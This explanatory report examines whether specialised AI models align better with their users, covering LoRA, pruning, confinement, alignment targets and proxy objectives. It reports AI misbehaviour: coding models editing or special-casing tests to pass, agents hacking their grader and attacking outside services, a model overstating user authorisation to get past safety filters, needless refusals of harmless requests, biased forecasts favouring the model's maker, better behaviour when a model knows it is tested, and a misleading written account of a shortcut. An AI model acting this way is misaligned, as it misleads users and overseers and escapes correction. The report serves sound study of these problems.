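# Specialised AI Models and Alignment with the People Who Use Them

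## The claim and the kinds of specialised model

A specialised AI model is built, trained, cut down or restricted to serve a single domain, task, group or person. Examples include Go-playing programs and a law firm's chatbot that is allowed to answer only questions about contracts. A general-purpose model learns from broad data without one intended task. The models behind the main chatbots are general-purpose, as the same model can draft an email, fix a program and explain a blood test.

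Some researchers, company heads and economists argue that specialised models are easier to align with the people who use them. A model is aligned with its user, in this sense, to the degree that its behaviour matches what the user intends, which can differ from the literal words of the request. The industry has instead favoured general models. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) observes that the most competent system in any one domain today is a general one, and that most domain-specific models are general models with some further training. Whether the argument is right therefore depends a good deal on what "specialised" means in a given case, which in turn depends on how developers make models.

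### How training shapes a model

A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input into an output. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

The basic procedure is clearest in narrow tools. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe how developers build such tools for police work, where a typical task is judging whether two photographs show the same face. The developers define the task, collect examples with correct answers, and choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the program's answers are from the correct ones. Training then repeatedly adjusts the program's weights slightly to reduce that error.

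Pretraining, the first and broadest stage for a language model, applies the same methods to a much less specific task. Developers feed the model billions of documents, and it learns to predict each piece of text from the text before it. No one has to label anything, since the correct prediction is already in the document. The model also develops abilities such as translation, summarising and programming, although nobody specified them.

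Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs an input with the output the developer wants, such as a question in English with the database command that answers it. Training makes the model more likely to give that output.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without worked answers. The model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, may come from people's ratings, a second model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The reward is nearly always a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and somebody has to choose it. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) that a loss function already expresses preferences, and that the people who rate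 a model's answers put their own judgement into it.

Fine-tuning in its plain form changes every weight, so each new speciality means storing another complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that multiply the signal as it passes through. Suppose one of these is $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Ordinary fine-tuning learns a change to it of the same size. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and writes the change as the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is tiny. For an input $x$ the output is then

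$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change in training, and $B$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. In GPT-3, where $d$ and $k$ can both be 12,288, setting $r$ to 4 means learning about 98,000 numbers for a matrix that holds 151 million. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, and the file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On their tests, this method did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better. Operators can swap these small files, called adapters, in and out of one shared model. Public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai offer a growing number of ready-made adapters, according to *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025).

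### The argument for going narrow

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued for domain-specific systems in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He worries that a superintelligence that could learn anything would keep improving, so people would have to contain and align it constantly and forever. Suleyman writes that he has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to that problem. He would rather build very capable systems that each address a concrete problem, with real restrictions on their autonomy. A series of "domain specific superintelligences", he argues, "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges". His main example is medicine, and he offers MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, as a sign of progress.

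The essay does not support that sentence with any comparison of narrow and general systems. It also combines containment and alignment, which Suleyman later distinguished. In a January 2026 post, reported by NDTV Profit in *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he defined containment as the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce the limits, and alignment as making it reflect human values and act in people's interests. Narrowness helps with containment fairly directly, but its effect on alignment is less clear. A diagnostic model could stay strictly within medicine and still steer patients towards the tests that earn its operator the most.

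Microsoft's own models are not all narrow either. TechRadar reported in *We need an AI that places humanity first* (2026) that Suleyman announced seven models in June 2026. They included models for single jobs such as images, voice, transcription and coding, but also the company's first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Reasoning models can work across many domains.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, starts from recent failures. Project Syndicate published his essay *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* in September 2026, and the Korea Times ran it in October, after a series of incidents with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Digital Trends reported in *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* that a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked into the system that was grading their performance. OpenAI's agents were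 also linked to attacks on Hugging Face and on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and nobody had asked for any of these actions.

Acemoglu suspects the problem lay in how the agents were trained, though a common reading was that they had become too powerful to control. Laboratories want one model to be good at coding, legal work and advanced mathematics, so they put it through reinforcement learning for each. Each round adjusts the whole model's weights towards a measurable target, such as task completion, benchmark scores or user approval. He thinks every round may involve a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns to score well on the target in ways that distort its behaviour elsewhere. The symptoms he lists include cheating on evaluations, overconfident wrong answers and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. He proposes using simpler metrics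 that are harder to game and keeping models to clear domains. If developers optimise a model for legal work and people use it only for that, its pursuit of legal metrics shouldn't cause wider problems.

Acemoglu calls this a suspicion, and adds that the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. The incidents don't settle the question. In the reasoning log he quotes, the agents noted that the exploit lay outside their intended scope, then carried on because the task was impossible and their peers were doing the same. They pursued their target single-mindedly, but a model trained on only one target might be just as single-minded. The agents were already pursuing a specific task, but their skills and their access to other people's computers were broad, so a narrow goal alone would not have protected Hugging Face.

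In his reply, Gans argues that Acemoglu has set up a false choice, since a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. He reads Acemoglu's remedy as "walls on use" and grants that people could probably build them. But he objects that confining AI to approved domains would leave experimentation to the few, and that the ways most people now use AI would never have developed. This objection doesn't settle whether specialised models serve their users better.

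Suleyman's and Acemoglu's arguments rest on four steps: a narrow task has a simpler goal, it presents fewer situations to test, a model for it needs fewer dangerous abilities, and such a model has fewer ways to cause side effects. Specialisation has other defenders, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun and his co-authors, and some of them give reasons for individual steps. On goals, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep The Future Human* that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. On testing, Relins and Birks point out that when inputs and outputs are bounded, developers can calculate error rates and break them down by ethnicity, gender or age. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may lack abilities that would help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.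 They add that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools, similar to the separate services proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, may be less likely to escape human control.

Each step can fail independently of the others. Relins and Birks prefer narrow tools for policing, but they cite the record of such tools in criminal justice as proof that a narrow tool is not necessarily safe. A model that estimates whether someone will reoffend outputs only a single probability, yet it can still reproduce the inequalities in its training data.

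### Five kinds of specialised model

The most specialised kind of model is one that its developers train from scratch on one task, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre puts AlphaGo among the least problematic AI systems, as capable but narrow and very controllable. All four steps hold for it. A game ends in a win or a loss, every situation is a position on a board, and the program has neither the knowledge nor the means to do anything except play. Narrowness is less reassuring in self-driving cars. They don't need to learn from a broad body of text, as Michaud and colleagues note, so their abilities can stay narrow, but they meet endless situations on the road and a mistake can kill someone.

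The boundary of this category is also unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, although the model appears specialised in predicting the structures of biological molecules. It does so because scientists can adapt models of this type to a variety of tasks.

A general model that a developer has fine-tuned for a domain is far more common. Hu and colleagues, for example, used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-3 to turn plain English questions into database commands. The goal is nearly as clear as in Go, because the command either fetches the right data or it doesn't. But LoRA adds $BA$ to the original weights, so anyone who holds the files can subtract it and get the general model back. The database assistant's weights still contain whatever GPT-3 had learned about poisons. The step about dangerous abilities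 therefore fails unless something else keeps users away from those abilities.

Fine-tuning is also in tension with Acemoglu's diagnosis. He blames the practice of retraining general models on narrow metrics, which is what a developer does when optimising a general model for legal work. The protection in his legal example must therefore come from the other condition, that nobody uses the model for anything else.

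Cutting down a general model targets the abilities themselves. In pruning, researchers estimate how much the model's error on the chosen task would change without each component, then delete the components that matter least. Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with other methods on handwritten digit recognition and on language models. If pruning also removes the unwanted skills, the model is less dangerous, and no clever request will bring them back. But in the toy networks that Michaud and colleagues examined in detail, wanted and unwanted skills were often tangled together. Even after they had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little extra training often restored some of the unwanted one.

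Confinement does not change the model's weights. The operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the model in a product, gives it instructions about its job and restricts its tools, data and permissions. Similarly, an earlier version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required companies building on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud to put strong technical limits on inputs and outputs, to make misuse beyond the application's intended purpose less likely. Acemoglu would like purpose-built, domain-specific models, but says in a parenthesis that applications that use only some of a general model's capabilities are more realistic.

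That is a large concession, because confinement restricts how a model is used but leaves the model itself general. European law distinguishes the general-purpose model from the systems that companies build on it, and Relins and Birks warn that the model's open-ended output, learned bias and fluent rationalisations "travel with the model" into bespoke tools that only look purpose-built. Safety then has to come from the confinement, which can be weak or strong. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) distinguishes instructions, which can fail under pressure, from permission controls, which do not depend on the model's internal state. The distinction is useful, but software enforces the permissions, and the OpenAI agents that hacked their own grading system show that a capable model can attack software.

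Confinement may also serve someone other than the user. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. The draft requires models to stay within their authorised scope and ranks an operator's policies above a user's instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). A bank's assistant that declines to discuss other banks' mortgages would be well confined but might still fail the user.

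Finally, a developer can adapt a general model to one person or group. AI companion apps are the most familiar products that aim to do this, and they already have tens of millions of users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suleyman wants everyone who would like a companion to have one that adapts to their life and pushes back when that is in their interest. This is an odd proposal in an essay that favours domain-specific systems, because such a companion serves one person but has to help with almost anything, including study, work and loneliness. The developer has no bounded set of situations to test, and there is no dangerous ability they could obviously leave out.

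Specialisation might improve a model's fit with one person's intentions, which is what alignment with the user means. But that fit is hard to score, and easy substitutes such as attention are misleading. Aguirre expects addictive feeds to give way to AI-generated content that companies customise for a single person to consume compulsively. A system like that would score perfectly if fit were measured by attention.

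## What it means for a model to serve its user's intentions

A person's intentions are one of several things a model could follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) lists six candidates: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He orders them so that each addresses an objection to the one before. He mostly considers one person directing one AI agent.

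A user's instructions can differ from their intentions, as an example from software development shows. Programmers write tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check that it gives the right result. Suppose a programmer at a payments company sees a test fail and asks a coding model to "make the tests pass".

### Six targets for one request

A model that follows instructions does what the words say. If asked to make the tests pass, it could delete the failing test or change the result that the test expects. The remaining tests would pass, but the code would still contain the fault. Gabriel compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. Gabriel also cites an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score, a proxy objective. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

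Some coding models break their user's instructions to pass tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in established coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written description of what the code should do. They told each model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% when one expected result was wrong and 54% when two tests required opposite results. Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests. OpenAI's models also used subtler methods, such as making the code recognise a particular test and return the expected result, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

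How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the request. On simpler tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told them to follow the description and not to modify the tests. When the prompt also told them to stop if they found a flawed test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%.

Gabriel's second target is what the person meant by the request. Here that is presumably a repair to the code, but sometimes the test is what needs changing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 fixes that coding agents made to speed up software, and found that 37% changed at least one test file. Most of those fixes added test cases, and only three removed any. A rule against ever changing tests would block a lot of ordinary work. Gabriel thinks that understanding the intention behind an instruction may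 require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Intentions can also be mistaken or harmful, and an agent that works fast will face choices that nobody's stated intention covers.

The third target is revealed preferences, which a model could infer from what people do. If our programmer has switched off failing tests every Friday afternoon for months, a model that learned from this would switch off this one too. But many goals can explain the same behaviour. The programmer may not care about the fault, may know that these tests fail at random, or may fear missing a deadline. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in rare events such as emergencies. Gabriel adds that people sometimes want things that harm them or others, and that they lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. A programmer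 who has worked for years with unreliable tests may have stopped expecting reliable ones.

Informed preferences, the fourth target, are what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. If the test had caught a fault that charges some customers twice, most programmers who knew this would want it fixed. But an informed person can still have bad aims. A programmer about to sell the company might know all about the fault and prefer to hide it.

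The fifth target is the person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health, education, autonomy and relationships. If the programmer were a student, the best response might be to explain the fault and let the student fix it. Gabriel prefers this target to the previous one because people agree more about the core of well-being than about which aims are rational. But he objects that something can be in a person's interest without the person being entitled to it. For example, hiding the fault might save the programmer's job, but the customers would still lose their money.

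Finally, a model can be aligned with values, so that it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. The customers now matter in their own right, so the model might refuse to conceal the fault even for a programmer who clearly and knowingly asked it to. Gabriel favours guiding principles of this kind because they can combine a person's direction with limits on what the model may do. He wants the principles to be chosen in a fair way that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than by developers trying to find the one true moral theory and program it in.

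*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to build on. It proposes that values are the criteria people use to make choices, except those that only serve a further end. Developers could then ask users which criteria guided their past choices. Honesty with customers might be one of our programmer's values, while a passing test is only a means to an end.

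The claim that specialised models are easier to align with their users mainly concerns the second target, but its defenders sometimes have other targets in mind. For example, Mustafa Suleyman's proposed companion would push back when that is in the user's interest, which would require aligning it with the fifth.

### Whether the intention exists before the exchange

Gabriel's second target assumes that the user has an intention to find. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that users often haven't formed one yet. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, then falls asleep while it floods the room. According to the paper, machine-learning researchers mostly assume that users have a stable intention and know what it is, but haven't fully stated it. Researchers in human-computer interaction,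 who study how people use software, tend to think that users form their intentions as they explore, compare and reflect.

If the intention is stable, a question is a way to buy missing information, and the model should ask when the information is worth the trouble. Jo and colleagues express the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}[M(\hat{y}_t)] + \lambda C_t$$

Here $M$ is the harm from giving the wrong response $\hat{y}_t$ at turn $t$, $C_t$ is the burden of gathering more context, such as the user's impatience, and $\lambda$ is the weight the system's designer gives that burden. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the code is at fault and not the test. A wrong guess would waste ten minutes of the programmer's time, and answering a question would take one minute. Guessing would waste two minutes on average, so with $\lambda$ at 1 the model should ask. At 95% certainty, guessing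 would waste half a minute on average, so the model should go ahead. If a wrong guess could result in customers being charged twice, the model should probably ask even at 95% certainty.

ImpossibleBench offers some evidence that models cheat less when they can stop and consult a person. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a person, cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The intention was stable in that experiment because the researchers had already decided that the written description took priority.

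Asking a question works less well if the user hasn't decided what they want. Our programmer may never have considered how the system should treat a late refund, and the failing test may be the first sign that somebody has to decide. If the model asked "Is the test wrong, or the code?", the programmer would then have no answer or give a hasty one. The model would be more useful if it explained how each choice would affect customers and let the programmer decide.

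Jo and colleagues describe three ways a model can fail to serve its user's intentions, and propose a measure for each. The model can execute a request before the user has worked out what they want, satisfy them today with something that serves them badly later, or anchor their later thinking with its first suggestion. The measure for premature execution scores each turn as $f \times u \times r$ and adds up the scores over the conversation. Here $f$ is how firmly the model commits to one version of the work and $u$ is how unclear the user's aims still are, both from 0 to 1, while $r$ is how much the user has to revise afterwards. A finished draft scores zero if the user already knew exactly what they wanted, and scores high if they didn't and had to rewrite it.

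The argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. Jo and colleagues tried two existing methods for training more collaborative models on scenarios in writing, education and advice, and judged the results by reading them. Models trained with one method tended to produce polished work too early, while those trained with the other asked generic questions that slowed the user down. Their proposed alternative, which they haven't built, would identify the type of task, then the stage the user has reached, then a suitable kind of help. They also concede that many users want quick answers and may find the extra friction paternalistic.

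Existing interfaces that help people form their intentions are almost all tied to one domain, such as coding or creative writing, and nobody has carried them over to general models. Jo and colleagues mention this mainly as a drawback, but it gives specialised products an advantage. A general-purpose model that receives a maths problem can't distinguish a student who needs to learn the method from an engineer who just needs the number. A tutoring program can be designed for the student, although it still has to identify which concept the student is missing.

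### Reliable execution and other meanings of alignment

Even a model that understood its user perfectly would be aligned in only one of the senses that researchers use. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three. Task Reliability means that a system does what we want it to do, and it is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Social Judiciousness means that a system, in the setting where people use it, doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover Avoidance means that a system isn't working towards harmful effects in the world, and it is motivated by worry about a future AI that people can no longer control.

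Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. Reducing a model's tendency to invent facts makes it more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about AI takeover may not welcome without extra safeguards. Training a model to produce inoffensive reasoning may please users but also teach the model to conceal what it is doing. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data, serves several aims at once. It is an open question how often the conflicts arise in practice, and they suggest experiments to measure this.

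The first definition almost guarantees that a good specialised model counts as aligned, because it equates alignment with performing the task competently. A chess program, for example, becomes better aligned by playing better chess. But competence does not make a model aligned in the other two senses. A specialised recommendation system that picks videos to maximise clicks may do this job extremely well while leaving people addicted or polarised. It is unlikely to take over anything, but that is because it lacks the abilities, so making its recommendations more reliable would add no protection.

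A second gap separates the developer's intentions from the user's. Jha and colleagues introduce Task Reliability as carrying out the tasks that users give, but in their summary they make the developer's intentions the standard. The developer of the recommendation system wants clicks, while the user may have wanted ten minutes of entertainment before bed.

### User, operator, developer and everyone else

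*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that alignment research has concentrated on the wishes of a single person. Commercial models have to satisfy several parties. The operator usually writes a system prompt, standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. These instructions can work against the user. A shop could tell its assistant to claim falsely that an item has nearly sold out. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model complies more often than recent Claude models did when a system prompt tells it to make false statements and it judges the harm to be low.

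Developers also have interests of their own. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to reduce the quality of the model's help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that the company was worried about rivals using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic switched to openly handing such requests to a weaker model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change on June 11. The secrecy was the worst part for users, because they may rely on an answer they don't know has been made worse, whereas a refusal lets them go elsewhere.

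Fulfilling a user's request can harm third parties. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences and well-being of others, and cites the spread of online misinformation as a possible result of satisfying users alone. Filters that block help with weapons and hacking are meant to protect outsiders, but they also catch some users' harmless requests. Understanding AI found that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to a weaker model, although Fable 5's developer soon fixed that case.

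A model can also put the user's task ahead of the developer's controls. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 either worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or started helper agents with those checks switched off. Anthropic judged that the model did this to finish the user's task. The user presumably wanted the task finished, but not by a model claiming permission they hadn't given.

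Specialisation changes these conflicts without removing them. Fable 5 needs strict filters because its underlying model is very good at hacking. A narrow model for contract law without that ability could do without the filters and bother its users less, while a specialised biology model would need strict filters more than most. An operator with a narrow product may also have stronger reasons to steer users than the developer of a general chatbot. Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, the operator would normally prevail when its aims conflict with a user's.

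### Value leakage

Sometimes a model's answer departs from what the user wanted even though no one asked it to. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested in *Value Leakage* whether a model's own values affect the information it gives. They define values as preferences that reflect a general principle, such as favouring the company that made the model. They infer these values from what the model says and does, and don't claim that it acts on them in every situation.

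In one test, a user is considering an investment in an AI company and asks for the chance that the AI bubble will pop within five years. The researchers changed only the company's name (Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI) and also asked the question with no investment mentioned. They wrote each version in three wordings and collected 1,000 answers to each wording, for a total of 21,000 answers per model. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance 6.5 percentage points lower, on average, when the user mentioned Anthropic than when the user mentioned another company. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. Two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro put the chance about 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

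The model may have taken the question to be about that particular company's prospects, and some of the reasoning logs read that way. Betley and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the company appeared only as a tag on someone else's post. The user asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with language models by 2035. Opus 4.7 still gave an estimate about 3.2 points higher when the tag was Anthropic's.

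Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its answers to the investment question, but it rarely disclosed that the conflict had affected its forecast. In the second test, it usually mentioned neither. The user wanted an accurate forecast, or at least a warning, but a general remark about a conflict of interest doesn't tell them which way to correct the forecast.

Career advice gave a clearer case. A user with an interesting job had been offered a duller but better-paid one, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which supports taking the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured leaving more strongly when Anthropic had made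 the offer. In this case, Fable 5 did disclose a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer was Anthropic's.

These effects are mostly small, and the researchers invented the tasks. They also developed the tests mainly on Claude models, so the results can't be used to rank the companies fairly. GPT models may simply have weaker preferences about OpenAI, but OpenAI's coding agent still favoured answers labelled as coming from an OpenAI model on one of two sets of questions.

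All the models in the study were general-purpose. If a bank confined Claude to investment questions, the model's weights wouldn't change, so the bias could well remain in the product where it matters most. But one result suggests that confinement could make the bias easier to remove. In the labelling test, agents had to choose the best of four answers in a file, all from the same model but under different names. The bias disappeared for both Claude and OpenAI's agent when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers, without the names. An operator with one well-understood task can work out which details are irrelevant and remove them before the model sees the request. That is much harder for a chatbot that people ask about everything.

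### How researchers measure alignment with the user

Instruction-following tests give a model requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They are easy to run and give clear results, but they measure only Gabriel's first target, so a model that deleted our programmer's tests would still score well. Tests that run over several turns often start with an incomplete request and reward the model for finding the missing part. Jo and colleagues object that these tests still assume a well-defined task and so leave out users who haven't made up their minds.

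In preference comparisons, people or another model read two answers and pick the better one. This can capture tone, clarity and much else that no program can check. But it can also reward sycophancy, and it inherits the problems of revealed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that preferences may be misinformed, harmful or underspecified. Comparing two answers can hardly reveal value leakage, which Betley and colleagues could detect only by averaging many answers to almost identical questions. A judge who reads one forecast of 30% and another of 33% has no reason to suspect either. An immediate rating also cannot show whether the user will still be satisfied in a month.

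Task outcomes are a closer measure of what a user wants from an agent. *FeatureBench* (2026), which asks coding agents to add features to existing software, counts a task as solved only if the tests for the new feature pass and the tests that passed before still do. It also searches the agent's logs for signs of cheating. But the tests cover only what their writers thought of. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing such benchmarks, looks for programs that implement the few functions the tests call and leave the rest of the requested work undone.

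Developers also measure needless refusal, usually as the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. The figure depends on who decides what is harmless and which part of the system they test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but its public version, Fable 5.1, sits behind separate filters that the company says will continue to block some harmless uses. These refusals can make a model much less useful to specialists, such as chemists. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

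All four measures depend on a model behaving in a test as it does at work. Value leakage fell in almost every model when Betley and colleagues added a line to one set of prompts saying that the prompts were part of an evaluation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026), a tentative study, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But on one task with a planted shortcut, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began by mentioning that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Some of Fable 5.2's runs had looked honest at first because the numbers in its written account differed from those in its code, and a user who read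 only the account would have missed the shortcut.

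## Whether a narrow task is easier to specify and test

The argument for specialised models starts with the claims that developers can write down the goal of a narrow task and that the task presents few enough situations for them to test the model thoroughly. Go has a goal they can write down, but most jobs do not, so developers train the system on a proxy objective that leaves out part of what people want. The harm this does depends on whether the system can affect the omitted part.

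### What happens to the things a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which a person gives a robot a job. The person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, whose amounts are $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The person's true utility $U(s)$ depends on all of them, but the robot works to raise a proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ that depends on only $J < L$ of them.

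In the model, more of any attribute is always better for the person, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot raises the proxy until it can go no higher, and nobody corrects the proxy along the way.

Under these assumptions, if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

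Suppose a school has 12 hours a week to divide among reading, arithmetic and music. The value of each subject is the square root of its hours, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The best timetable gives every subject 4 hours and scores $\sqrt{4}+\sqrt{4}+\sqrt{4}=6$. If the school uses a timetabling program that maximises a proxy counting only reading and arithmetic, the program gives those subjects 6 hours each and music none, and the true score is $\sqrt{6}+\sqrt{6}\approx 4.90$.

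A narrower program might control only the hours for reading and arithmetic, with music fixed at 4. With the same incomplete proxy, the program then gives each of its two subjects 4 hours, and the schedule gets the full score of 6. But narrowing the task protects only what the program no longer controls. If the proxy counts only reading, the program gives reading 8 hours and arithmetic none, and the score is $\sqrt{8}+\sqrt{4}\approx 4.83$. That is slightly worse than the score from the program that controlled all three subjects but had a better proxy.

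Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the attributes a proxy omits stay constant, a person can choose the proxy so that any gain in it is an equal gain in true utility. They offer this as a reason to limit a system's side effects, but concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A narrow system with no access to those attributes automatically keeps them constant. Limiting what a system can affect is different from limiting how hard it optimises, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists as another response to flawed objectives. AlphaGo, for example, optimises extremely hard but can't affect anything beyond the board.

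It is less clear how bad the outcome gets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold: pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the first condition excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. It therefore excludes the school, whose score can't fall below zero, even though dropping music does damage.

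Neth suggests a different condition. Optimising a proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they started if some omitted attribute matters so much that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The best timetable without music scores 4.90, so following the proxy would hurt a school that began with 3 hours of each subject (5.20) but help one that began with 2 hours of each (4.24), even though it would lose its music lessons. A flawed proxy can bring improvements where things were badly run before, which probably makes the flaw harder to notice.

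Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by regularly revising the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at that moment. Neth replies that this requires measuring everything that matters, and that people usually use proxies because they can't. Revising the proxy is more realistic when the missing attribute is hard to notice at first but measurable once someone looks for it.

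### Two narrow systems with flawed targets

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors, and they use commercial software to help choose the patients. The software's task is narrow. It uses one year's insurance claims to produce a risk score for the next. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example with the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For its programme, the hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

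The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. It predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost similar amounts, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. But Black patients had less access to treatment, so they cost less than white patients who were equally ill. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the algorithm as a well-known case of label bias, in which the recorded outcome a model learns to predict differs systematically from the one people care about.

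At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

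This resembles the timetable that dropped arithmetic. The programme existed to address illness, so no boundary around the task could have protected that aim. Cost was also a simple metric of the kind Acemoglu calls for, and the failure didn't depend on the algorithm gaming it. Chicago Booth reports that the researchers thought the choice of cost was reasonable in some ways, because sicker people tend to cost more.

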